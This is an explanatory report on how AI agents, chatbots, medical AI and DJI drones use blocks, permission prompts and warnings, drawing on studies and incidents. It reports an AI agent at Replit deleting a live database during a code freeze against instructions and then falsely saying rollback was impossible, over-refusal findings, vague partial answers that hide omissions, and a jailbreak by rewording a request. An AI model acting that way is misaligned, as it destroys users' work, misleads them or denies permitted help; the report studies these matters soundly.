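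The gap between 90.3% denied and 93% approved is probably due mostly to differences in the cases tested. OpenAI tested unintended data transfers, weakened security and irreversible operations, which a reviewer can often recognise from the command. Yang and colleagues tested whether the agent kept to the right files, jobs and branches. Even when the scope was stated, Codex seemed to base its decisions more on danger than on permission. Among the actions it rated as poorly authorised, it blocked all 46 it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 it rated medium-risk. That may suit a user who mainly fears disaster, but it enforces an operating envelope poorly.

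### Which questions people consider

According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. Like the doctors' 90% override rate, the 97% approval rate proves little by itself, since most of the commands are probably harmless.

A plan describes the work in ordinary language, and the user knows better than anyone whether it is what they wanted. Some of the 39% are probably requests for a different design, unrelated to safety. By contrast, a permission prompt shows a command, and the user has to work out its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of them. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

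Developers' own accounts fit this explanation. For *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents. The most common reason for stepping in was that the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction (65%); only 34% cited a risky or destructive command. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action, such as internet access or reading sensitive files, without close review. Knowing about the risks did not seem to make developers more careful either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the others.

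Another survey, *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), found that 47.7% of 107 software practitioners said they read permission requests carefully, while 20.6% said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These are self-reports, and the 47.7% is hard to reconcile with the 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment. But 76.6% said they checked requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully, which suggests that prompts limited to such actions would get more attention.

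People can do much better when they understand what they are being asked to approve. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or announcing publicly that the user was travelling. Participants who had to approve every action stopped 59.6% of the overreaching ones and let through 94.1% of the required ones. The prompts described each action in plain words, with the amount or recipient. Participants also had good reason to keep reading the prompts, because there were only 18 and more than a third deserved a refusal.

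In the cost model's terms, these participants heeded about 60% of true warnings and 6% of false ones. With the detector from the worked example, blocking would do better than asking once an unsafe action did about 13 times as much harm as a false block. Anthropic's figures roughly suggest that users stop 13.6% of dangerous commands and 3% of harmless ones. At those rates the threshold would be about 6, only slightly above the 5.5 for users who can't tell dangerous commands from harmless ones at all.

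Yan also tested two ways of asking less often. In one group, a model let eight harmless actions through and asked about the other ten. These participants stopped 53.9% of the overreaching actions, so fewer prompts did not make them more vigilant, at least within one short session. Another group wrote standing rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask" rather than "allow" or "never" for 114 of 140 rules, but approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions the assistant asked about. Overall, they stopped only about 40%, yet felt as much in control as the other participants. Some of this group joined after random assignment had ended, but the result was similar without them.

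Choosing "Ask" only postpones the decision until the assistant makes a specific and often plausible request, even though the setting looks cautious when people choose it.

### Users who switch the prompts off

Many developers remove permission prompts. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt. For 5% the rule covered any command, and another 43% had allowed everything that runs through a programming language such as Python, which is nearly as broad. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI had done this too. Automatic approval contributed to 80 of the reported cases of damaged files. The users had accepted the risk to avoid hundreds of prompts per session.

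For these people, the realistic alternative to an automatic check is no check. Anthropic said in March that its check was a substantial improvement for anyone who skipped permissions, but arguably worse for anyone who carefully reviewed every action. The August experiment suggests that few people review every action carefully.

People also switch prompts off for reasons other than annoyance. According to a summary by Blockchain.News, Anthropic's *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions and found that new users approved everything automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They seem to have stopped approving each step and started watching for trouble. Anthropic notes that manual approval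 was the default at the time, so part of the shift may only reflect people changing the settings to suit their preferences. Watching works well when an agent spends ten minutes on the wrong design, but badly for a deletion, which may be over in a second.

Anthropic also compared harm in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This agrees with the experiment but is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode, perhaps according to the task, and a model graded the harm. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged auto mode sessions more readily for trivial reasons, the 2.4% would make auto mode look safer than it is.

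### Who can lift a block

Interactive Claude Code sessions now start in auto mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Most of auto mode's blocks are soft limits for the user, because the agent may ask for approval after a block, and Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Anthropic has also added "hard denies" for actions such as sending code or passwords to an outside service. Auto mode's check never approves these actions, which makes them hard limits for the agent, but the user can still leave auto mode or run the command personally.

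An organisation can add its own hard denies, which block an action even when an employee asks for it. It can also set the default mode or disable auto mode. A software project's files can't switch a user into auto mode or turn off the permission checks, which matters because developers often download projects written by strangers.

Auto mode also suspends any rule broad enough to let arbitrary code run, and restores it when the user changes mode. This overrides the user's choice, but fairly mildly, since one keystroke undoes it and many users wrote such a rule only to avoid prompts that auto mode no longer shows.

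*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found that users often had to choose between frequent prompts and an automatic reviewer that they could barely see or control. In the Claude chatbot, for example, the setting "Needs approval" sometimes let a model approve an action without telling the user, who could prevent this only by blocking the tool entirely. This is arguably worse than having no prompt, because the user may rely on a prompt that never appears.

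Software could also learn what each person would allow. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues predicted the data-sharing decisions of 205 participants with 85.1% accuracy. But they found that people commonly granted too much or too little access, and a system that predicts such decisions well will repeat those mistakes.

### Asking only about some kinds of action

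Agents that shop or send email need rules that work for non-technical users. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* sorts the actions of Operator, an early web-browsing agent, by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could reverse them. Buying the wrong pair of shoes does little harm, so Operator asks the user before it pays. OpenAI considered stock trading too risky and blocked it altogether.

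A later product, ChatGPT agent, works similarly. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the agent asks before completing a purchase or sending an email. On sensitive sites, such as a bank's, a "watch mode" pauses the agent when the user becomes inactive or leaves the conversation. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* help page lists both safeguards.

In OpenAI's tests, its agent asked for confirmation in 91% of the cases where it should have, which the company considers an underestimate, and in 100% of financial transactions. It was supposed to refuse some tasks, such as transfers between accounts, but did so in only 89% of tests. The refusals, which users might take for a hard limit, were therefore less reliable than the requests for confirmation. Because both behaviours come from the model's training, denying the agent permission to move money from a bank account would be safer than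 relying on either.

Under this scheme, prompts are rare and concern details such as prices and recipients, which Yan's participants handled fairly well. But OpenAI's figures measure whether the agent asks, not whether the user's answer prevents a mistake.

### A deleted database

Replit runs a service on which people build software by telling an agent what they want. In July 2025, the agent deleted entrepreneur Jason Lemkin's live database. The AI Incident Database's *Replit* page records that this happened during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software, and after the agent had repeatedly been told not to make changes.

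Those instructions were only text for the model to follow. At the time, Replit used one database for previews, testing and the live product, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*. The agent's ordinary development access therefore included the live data, and nothing outside the model prevented the deletion. The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible. He recovered the data but lost about 100 hours of work on a demonstration app.

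Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible", Fortune (2025) reported. Replit began automatically separating development databases from live ones "to prevent this categorically", Masad wrote in a post quoted by The Stack. He did not propose firmer instructions. According to Replit's documentation, the two databases now run on different infrastructure.

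An approval prompt might have saved the data if Lemkin had read it, though the testers' record gives little reason to expect that he would have. An automatic check would have had a good chance of saving it because he had stated the rule explicitly. However, the checks that Yang and colleagues tested let through 8% to 26% of forbidden actions even after the user had spelled out the scope. If the development and live databases are separate, an agent working on the development copy can't delete live data, even if it badly misreads an instruction. The separation causes little inconvenience because an agent seldom needs live data to build an app, but anyone who wants it to repair live records has to arrange that separately.

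Replit also added a planning-only mode, in which users can work out changes with the agent without risking the live code. The mode gives users a plan to accept or reject, and Claude Code users are much more willing to reject plans.

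## Tests and user studies of language models

Replit could block its agent's access to the live database. A chatbot mostly produces text, so there is often nothing to block access to, and the model itself has to recognise requests it should not answer. This is hard partly because nobody has written down everything a general-purpose model is for.

### Who decides what is out of scope

A general-purpose language model has no short list of intended uses, unlike software that looks for strokes on adult brain scans. Its developer trains it on text about almost everything, tests it on a sample of tasks and offers it to people who will ask about anything. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, point out that developers neither designed these models for medical use nor properly assessed them for it, yet patients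 ask them about symptoms and test results. Read strictly, the definition of an operating envelope would exclude every medical question, even how to clean a grazed knee.

Several parties set the limits. The developer's policy covers what the model may tell any user. A business that deploys the model usually limits the model to one task. The right answer can also depend on the user's age or situation, since a pharmacist and a 13-year-old should not always get the same reply about a medicine.

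Suppose an adult with toothache took two 500 mg paracetamol tablets three hours ago and asks a bank's chatbot whether they can take two more.

| Response | What the customer reads | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The assistant can only help with banking. | Someone who has already taken too many tablets gets no hint that this is urgent. |
| Referral | The assistant can't advise on medicines, but the leaflet or a pharmacist can. Anyone who has taken more than the packet allows should get medical help at once. | The customer may not bother to check. |
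| Partial answer | Doses need a gap between them, and there is a daily maximum. | The customer still doesn't know whether three hours is long enough. |
| Full answer with a caution | Adults should usually wait at least four hours and take no more than eight tablets in 24 hours. Some people need less, so check the leaflet. | The customer may have liver disease, or the model may get a less familiar drug wrong. |

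The refusal is a hard limit and the full answer is a warning. The partial answer falls in between, but it isn't a soft limit, because the customer can't override it to get the rest.

The full answer is probably best from a general-purpose assistant, since the number is on every packet. The bank has good reason to prefer the referral, because it has not tested its chatbot on medicines and the customer loses only a minute or two. The bare refusal is hard to defend in either setting, because a referral is just as easy to give and helps a customer in danger much more.

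### How developers choose a response

Until 2025, OpenAI mainly trained its models either to comply fully or to refuse, depending on what the user seemed to intend. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) show in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* how easily a change of wording could defeat this approach. They asked OpenAI's o3 model twice for the electrical details needed to set off a firework composition from a distance. The model refused when the request began by asking how to light the material, but answered fully when the same request was worded like an engineering problem.

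The company's newer method, safe completions, is based on the safety of the model's answer rather than the user's apparent intent. The model learns to choose between a direct answer, a high-level answer that leaves out operational detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. During training, each answer gets a safety score and a helpfulness score between 0 and 1, and the reward is the product of the two. In a hypothetical example, a detailed but dangerous answer might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A curt refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1, while a refusal with useful alternatives might get a reward of 0.6. Training therefore favors the most useful answer the policy allows. The model should still refuse if a user states an intention to do harm, even when the information would otherwise be allowed.

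OpenAI tested safe completions on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. GPT-5, which was trained with safe completions, gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on prompts with unclear intent and 10 points on malicious ones. The two models differ in many other ways, so a second comparison, in which only the safety training differed, is more informative. In that comparison, safe completions improved safety on prompts with unclear intent and made little difference to safety on other prompts. Among safe answers to malicious prompts, helpfulness rose by more than one point on a four-point scale. Part of that gain comes from the scale itself, which by definition gives a bare refusal the lowest score.

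Outside reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, broadly agreed with the automatic grading. In the controlled comparison, they rated 90% of the new method's answers safe, compared with 87% for refusal training. They found the new method's answer more helpful in 53% of pairs and less helpful in 30%. Unsafe answers also became less harmful. On prompts about biological risks, graders put 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers in the two most harmful categories, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's.

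Safe completions suit requests like the firework circuit, where the danger lies in the detail. They are of little use to the customer with toothache, who needs the number that such an answer would leave out. *ALTSTEER* (2026) does not change which requests the model refuses, but adds an explanation and constructive alternatives to the refusals, which makes them more like the bank's referral.

OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, ranks OpenAI's own rules first, then the instructions of the business that deploys the model, then the user's. A bank can therefore confine its assistant to banking, and a customer is not supposed to be able to persuade it to discuss other topics.

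Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, mostly explains why Claude should behave in certain ways and leaves it to use judgement, with firm rules for a few especially high-stakes cases. Under the constitution, Claude should tell users what it can't help with, so that they can look elsewhere, and point them to emergency services when a life is at risk, even if a business instructs otherwise.

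The division between rules and judgement fits fairly well with weighing the harm a block could prevent against the harm done by false blocks. A firm rule makes sense for requests such as help towards a biological weapon, where the possible harm is far greater than the harm from false blocks. The right answer to a question about a drug dose depends on who is asking and why, which the people writing a rule can't know in advance. The drawback of relying on judgement is that a business can't predict exactly what the model will do, and outsiders will find it harder to establish that the model got a case wrong.

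### Limits for minors

Character.AI, a service on which people chat with invented characters, went from warning users to enforcing a limit on minors in about a year. At the end of 2024 it was adding reminders that a character is not a real person and a notice after an hour's use. In October 2025, facing lawsuits from parents, it announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by 25 November. Until then it capped their chat time, initially at two hours a day. Teenagers could still make videos and stories with the characters.

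A teenager who has exchanged thousands of messages with a character already knows that it is software, so the reminders gave them no new information and still left them to end the conversation themselves. The ban does not depend on their self-control, but it also stops harmless chats, and some teenagers will presumably move to a service with fewer safeguards.

An age ban also needs a way to detect users' ages. As an invented example, suppose 10% of users are minors, and the service correctly flags 90% of them but also flags 5% of adults. Out of 1,000 users, it would block 90 minors and 45 adults and miss 10 minors. If the adults can get back in by showing identification, the ban is only a soft limit for them. Age is at least a single fact that someone can verify, whereas a system that tried to recognise every harmful conversation would have to judge each one as it developed.

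### Whether models keep to an assigned task

*OffTopicEval* measures how well models stay within the limits a business sets. The researchers gave each model 21 jobs, including bank assistant, with written instructions on what to answer, what to refuse and how to resist manipulation. They asked questions within each job and general-knowledge questions clearly outside it. They also had another model disguise the off-topic questions as part of the job, so a chemistry problem might appear inside a query about a loan.

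| Model | In-scope questions answered | Plain off-topic questions refused | Disguised off-topic questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.0% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% | 78.0% |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |

The developers of the top three models have since released stronger ones, so the ranking is out of date. The spread in scores matters more, because a business that picks a small, cheap model for customer service may get one that hardly maintains its boundary.

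The benchmark combines the three rates into one score, which puts Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro almost level at about 97, but they would perform quite differently for a real bank. If 100 of every 10,000 requests were off-topic, Gemini would refuse about four more of those than Claude, but it would also turn away about 520 customers with proper banking questions, compared with about 19 for Claude. Gemini would be the better choice only if one off-topic answer did more than 100 times as much harm as one false refusal.

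The off-topic questions were harmless, and a bank loses little when its assistant answers a history question. The researchers treat such answers as a sign that the business has lost control of the model. This is fairly persuasive, since the same weakness could lead the assistant to answer a question about medicines or make a promise that the bank never authorised. But few customers disguise their questions, so the rates for plain questions are probably a better guide to everyday use.

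The researchers then added an instruction after each question to disregard the preceding text and focus on the original rules, which helped some models a great deal. Llama-3.3 refused 85.4% of disguised questions, up from 4.2%, and still answered 98.3% of in-scope ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refused 93.8% of disguised questions, up from 37.3%, but the share of in-scope questions it answered fell from 96.7% to 56.6%. A fix that works for one business's chatbot could therefore make another's refuse many questions it should answer.

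Llama-3.3, in the role of a human-resources assistant, also refused fewer off-topic questions after failing once. It normally refused 99.6% of plain off-topic questions, but only 53.0% after it had answered a single disguised one. This is a good argument for a separate check that evaluates each message on its own, because an earlier mistake in the conversation would not affect the check.

Other benchmarks test for over-refusal with harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, such as how to kill a process on a computer. Outright refusals seem to have become rare, at least on one demanding subject. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) tested 20 models on the law that governs military operations, and the highest refusal rate it lists is 1.7%. Claude 4.5 Haiku, one of the newer models, refused 1.1% of the questions. The refusals were concentrated in questions about when soldiers may use force and how they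 must treat detainees. A soldier may badly need the answers to such questions, so a low average refusal rate can hide mistaken refusals in the areas where they do the most harm.

### How people react to refusals

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, showed 480 Americans a total of 3,840 chatbot responses to requests that could be innocent or harmful. Each request came with a motive for the participant to imagine. For example, someone asking for classic jokes might be compiling a light-hearted book, or looking for material to offend people. In each response, the chatbot either complied fully, refused flatly, refused with an explanation, offered something related instead, or gave what the researchers call partial compliance.

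People liked full compliance best, whatever motive they were assigned. Their second choice was partial compliance, which provoked less than half as much negative reaction as a flat refusal. They also found a refusal more acceptable when it came with an explanation, much as drivers in Inagaki's simulator accepted an intervention better when they could see the reason for it.

Zheng and colleagues recommend partial compliance as a design principle, but they define it as a deliberately vague or incomplete response that does not mention that anything is missing. The person with toothache would read general remarks about spacing doses and could easily mistake them for a complete answer. OpenAI's high-level answers are better in this respect when they make clear what they leave out, as GPT-5's answer to the firework question did. Partial compliance may be popular partly because people don't notice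 the refusal, in which case a version that disclosed the omission would be less popular.

The study also suggests that complaints are a poor guide to which refusals are mistaken. Participants who played malicious users and were correctly refused reacted more negatively than those who played innocent users and were mistakenly refused. These participants were role-playing, and real wrongdoers may expect to be refused. Still, a company that loosened its limits wherever users were angriest could end up helping people with malicious motives.

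Nine language models rarely used partial compliance in tests. The reward models that developers use to score answers during training often ranked partial compliance last, so training probably discourages it.

### The decline of medical disclaimers

Warnings have also been disappearing from chatbots' answers to medical questions. Sharma and colleagues put 500 common questions to models released between 2022 and 2025, three times each, and checked the answers for explicit statements that the model was not a medical professional or could not give medical advice. Such disclaimers appeared in 26.3% of answers from models released in 2022, 12.4% for 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025.

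The 2022 figure is a weak baseline because it comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Even that model put a disclaimer on only 0.3% of its answers about medication safety and drug interactions, compared with 80.7% of those about mental health.

Sharma and colleagues did not count advice to consult a doctor, but Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026) did in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, and found that 97% of 908 answers from four models recommended seeing a professional. Their questions came from patients describing undiagnosed symptoms, for which such advice is more natural than for a typical web search. Both results can therefore be right. Models largely stopped saying that they are not doctors but kept telling people to see one, which is arguably more useful because the user learns what to do.

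The models gave stronger advice when the case was more urgent, but they also gave it when it was unnecessary. Human raters judged that 77 of the 227 patients could manage with online advice at first. Three of the four models advised 88% or 89% of all patients to see a professional, without any condition such as the symptoms getting worse. Even if every patient with a more urgent problem got that advice, about two-thirds of the 77 must have got it too. People who often receive such advice for minor complaints may well stop noticing it.

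Disclaimer rates for answers about medical images vary so much that no trend is clear. Sharma and colleagues' average of 1.05% for 2025 models is hard to reconcile with their own figures of 26% to 69% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. They found disclaimers on almost none of GPT-4o's answers by late 2024, but *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models* reports them on 96.9% of GPT-4o's answers about children's hip X-rays. In *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, a study of back pain, Claude 4.5 Sonnet added a disclaimer to every answer about text and to none about images. The type of question and the definition of a disclaimer seem to matter at least as much as the model.

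A disclaimer is most useful if it appears on the answers most likely to be wrong. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* tested this on ten invented eye emergencies. For DeepSeek R1, the share of answers with a disclaimer had almost no linear relationship to the share that could have caused harm. Disclaimers like these don't help users tell good answers from bad ones, so losing them may matter less than it seems.

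### Whether warnings change what people do

In *Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants*, Bickmore, Ólafsson and O'Leary (2021) had 32 people ask simulated voice assistants about medicines and receive harmful advice. Those also warned not to act on it before talking to a doctor were much more likely to say they would contact one. But the researchers asked about their plans right after the warning, which had in effect told them what to answer.

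Weaker notices have been less effective. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) tested ChatGPT's standard notice that it can make mistakes and that users should check important information. About 100 people per group read a one-sided article on economics. The notice had no detectable effect on their trust in AI or their agreement with the article. A longer explanation of why AI text can be wrong lowered their general trust but not their reliance on the article. Apparently, people can accept that chatbots make mistakes without doubting the text they are reading. In a second experiment, correcting the article's specific claims reduced its influence.

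The evidence from medical chatbots is weaker. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, showed 115 people 15 conversations and found no consistent relationship between disclaimers and whether people would seek a second opinion. The conversations also differed in illness, accuracy and tone, so the study can't isolate the effect of the disclaimer. However, 36% agreed with an inaccurate answer about a headache with disturbed vision, which shows why people need some protection. In *The Transparency Trap* (2026), 52 mostly young and highly educated respondents rated disclaimers as ineffective, but the researchers did not check whether the respondents had read them.

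In a stronger test, Bo, Wan and Anderson (*To Rely or Not to Rely?*, 2024) randomly assigned 400 people to four groups. Everyone answered two hard logic questions and estimated the number of beans in two jars, then answered again after seeing advice from GPT-4o. The researchers had arranged for the advice to be good about as often as bad. One group saw the plain advice, and another saw it with a fixed reminder to verify it. For the third group, the researchers highlighted the words where the model's uncertainty was highest. The fourth group got reasoning that implied an answer without stating it.

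A useful warning leads people to reject more bad advice but not more good advice. On the logic questions, only the fixed reminder clearly did this. The highlighting and the implied answers made people rely more on themselves when the advice was bad, but also tended to make them ignore more of the good advice. On the bean task, nothing improved people's ability to tell good advice from bad.

Surprisingly, the plainest warning did best, but the benefit may not last. Each participant saw the reminder only four times, and Bo and colleagues expect people to get used to it. No group gave significantly more correct answers than the group with plain advice. The review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) cites the experiment as the most direct evidence that warnings change awareness more readily than behaviour. This slightly understates the effect of the reminder, which changed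 behaviour on one of the two tasks.

General warnings to distrust the AI don't seem to help much either. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, researchers told some participants to be suspicious of the AI and check every piece of advice. These instructions improved performance in only one of four experiments.

Expressing uncertainty about a particular answer can have a much larger effect. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% with "I am certain it's". The first phrase works almost like a refusal. A model that hedged every answer this way would lose most of its usefulness, and the phrase protects people only if the model uses it when it is likely to be wrong.

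Milder hedges may go unnoticed. Denecke and Gabarron's participants generally thought the chatbot sounded confident even when it called something "probably just eye strain". In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), participants could check medical answers through links or a search. Many treated the stated uncertainty as a rough cue rather than a measurement. Some complained that they could not tell where the uncertainty came from, and others simply trusted the AI.

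### Withholding a prediction

If people can't properly discount a doubtful answer, the system could withhold it. Designers of this approach, called selective prediction, usually assume that people then decide as well as they would have without AI. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) tested how people respond, using wildlife photographs in which an animal may be only a speck on the horizon. Each participant judged 80 images on which the AI was too unsure to decide. Depending on the image, they saw the AI's guess, a message that it had deferred to them, both, or neither.

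People were most accurate when they knew that the AI had deferred but did not see its guess. Knowing that it had deferred may have prompted them to look harder, and seeing its guess could have misled them. The researchers had chosen the images so that the AI was wrong on half of them, which made its guesses worthless on average. Guesses that were right 70% of the time might have been worth showing.

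The result did not fully carry over to medicine. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 US clinicians descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure. A patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or any combination of them, and each condition needs its own treatment. The clinicians first treated three patients without AI. For six more patients, some clinicians saw all of the AI's predictions. For the others, the researchers withheld predictions that were probably harmful and showed a message that the model deferred to the clinician.

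These are the results for the predictions that the system would withhold, nearly all of which were wrong:

| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians did not give | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the AI's wrong predictions removed the extra unneeded treatments, but as many patients went untreated as when those predictions were shown. Compared with having no AI, withholding led to a statistically significant increase in missed treatments, while the difference in overall accuracy could be due to chance. In this condition, missing a treatment may well be more dangerous than giving an unnecessary one.

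Clinicians had to confirm beforehand that a deferral did not indicate whether the patient had the condition. Some probably still read it as a sign that the patient did not. Others may have given more weight to the conditions for which they could see a prediction. This second explanation would also help explain the difference from the wildlife study, where the AI gave either its whole answer or none. It is another reason to be wary of partial answers, because the part people can see may distract them from what is missing.

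The test by Jabbour and colleagues favored withholding in one way, because it used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide. The system therefore withheld every wrong prediction, and only about 11% of what it withheld was correct. A real system would have to rely on the model's confidence and would let some errors through.

Experience with decision-support tools may help clinicians when an AI withholds predictions. Among the 78 clinicians who had used such a tool before, withholding brought accuracy back to its level without AI, and missed treatments rose by 2 percentage points, compared with 13 among the other 181. The experienced group also contained more physicians, so familiarity with the tools may not be the reason. A hospital could ask clinicians to record their own view of all three conditions before any prediction appears, so that a withheld prediction could not affect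 their first judgement.

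## Field studies and surveys of drones, cars, browsers and aircraft

For more than ten years, drones made by the Chinese company DJI would not take off in certain places, such as next to a major airport, unless DJI unlocked them. DJI has replaced these no-fly zones with warnings that the pilot can dismiss. It made the change in the European Union in 2024, in the United States on 13 January 2025, and in its other markets starting on 17 November 2025, according to DroneDJ's *DJI's global drone geofencing update puts pilots in charge* (2025). DJI dominates the market for small drones, so a large share of the world's drone pilots went from a hard limit to a warning within about two years.

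### Why DJI removed its no-fly zones

In a post defending the US change, DJI argued that aviation regulators hold the pilot responsible for a flight, and that none had made this kind of electronic fence, called geofencing, compulsory in over a decade. The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), had chosen other tools, such as Remote ID, a signal that works like a number plate, and LAANC, an automated service that can immediately approve a flight near an airport.

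DJI's zones also followed an international template for airports that did not always match the FAA's maps. A pilot with instant FAA approval still had to apply to DJI and wait for someone to review the request, which was a serious problem for emergency services. DJI's head of policy, Adam Welsh, told the Associated Press that the company had processed more than a million such requests in 2024 (*US airports face an increasing collision risk as drone use spikes*, The Independent). He added that no other manufacturer used geofencing.

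The drone could detect its location but not whether the pilot had permission to fly there, so it blocked surveyors with FAA approval as well as tourists without it. AVweb reported that researchers at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University had recommended in 2018 that manufacturers connect their geofencing to the FAA's approval service and issue unlock codes for authorised flights. That could have spared DJI much of the manual reviewing while keeping the block for everyone else. DJI's post compares the warnings only with the old, slow system, not with this alternative.

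The post also describes the zones as an educational tool that was never meant for enforcement, which is hard to reconcile with a drone that would not take off.

DJI's former head of policy, Brendan Schulman, wrote that there was "substantial evidence" that geofencing had contributed significantly to aviation safety, especially by stopping pilots who did not know the rules. Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones in restricted areas* (2025) reports that owners of drones under 250 grams can switch Remote ID off, so these drones may lack the number plate that DJI mentions.

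A former member of a counter-drone team wrote in Commercial UAV News that pilots could always get around a drone's built-in no-fly zones with an unlock code or a hack, but that doing so took time. He recalled dozens of occasions when his team saw someone in restricted airspace turning a drone off and on, trying to work out why the motors would not start. Police could then find the pilot and explain the rules before the drone took off. A block that only delays people can therefore be useful if someone is ready to act during the delay.

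When drones only warn, regulators have to rely more on punishment. The FAA fined several drone operators in 2025 and suspended or revoked licences (FAA, 2026), but it has to find the operator first. The European Commission wants to make operators easier to find. According to Unmanned Airspace's *European Commission proposes radical overhaul of the European Union's C-UAS capabilities*, it planned to propose rules under which a drone would not take off until someone had entered an operator number. This hard limit on anonymity would not keep anyone away from a runway, but it would be much easier to enforce without false blocks, since any registered pilot could satisfy it in seconds.

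### Drone flights before and after the change

The best evidence on how the old zones worked comes from Tampa, Florida, where Wallace and colleagues (2019) recorded 258 flights by DJI drones over 19 days. At the time, DJI had four kinds of zone. Restricted Zones blocked flight, and Authorization Zones had a block that the pilot could override. Enhanced Warning Zones required the pilot to acknowledge a message, and Warning Zones only displayed one.

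| Zone | Flights detected inside it |
|---|---|
| Restricted | 0 |
| Authorization | 2 |
| Enhanced Warning | 129 |
| Warning | 227 |

Some flights crossed more than one zone. The researchers concluded that geofencing works only if it restricts the flight to some degree. The same university's study of 192 flights at Daytona Beach reached a similar conclusion.

The numbers do not show what share of pilots heeded the warnings, because the sensor could detect only people who flew. If 1,290 pilots had seen the Enhanced Warning message and nine in ten had decided not to fly, the researchers would still have counted 129 flights. The zones also cover different areas. Restricted Zones lie close to runways, where fewer people would want to fly anyway, whereas a Warning Zone may cover a whole neighbourhood near a hospital helipad. Still, the count of zero gives the critics some support.

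No published data allow a proper comparison of DJI flights before and after the company removed its US zones. *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (Wallace, Rice, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a study for the FAA, came close. It used Remote ID receivers to log thousands of flights in Indiana and Florida, but its data ended before the removal. Wallace and colleagues predicted that incursions would increase. Their receivers recorded each drone's model and position, so somebody could repeat the study at the same sites and count the flights inside the former zones.

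That study also showed the limits of Remote ID, which DJI was relying on. The receivers worked only at short range, and most flights were too brief for anyone to intervene. Near the three airports they checked, the researchers could match only 19% to 53% of flights to a LAANC approval. The other flights may have had another kind of permission, but nobody could have told from the signal.

Reported sightings are a poor substitute for such data. The FAA receives more than 100 reports of drones near airports each month from pilots, police and the public, according to its *Drone Sightings Near Airports*. The Debrief's *We are Going to Have a Catastrophic Event* (2025) gives 327 reports for the first quarter of 2024, when the US zones were still in force, and 411 for the same quarter a year later. DJI's change probably does not explain the rise, because Magill's *FAA Data Shows Drone Sightings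 Near Airports Nearly Doubled in Second Quarter* (2026) gives 320 for the first quarter of 2026, slightly fewer than before the change. The high figure for 2025 followed a wave of "mystery drone" sightings in New Jersey, which had prompted many people to watch the sky. The near-doubling in Magill's title is between the first and second quarters of 2026 and is mostly due to the weather, since the second quarter had 617 reports in 2025 and 601 in 2026.

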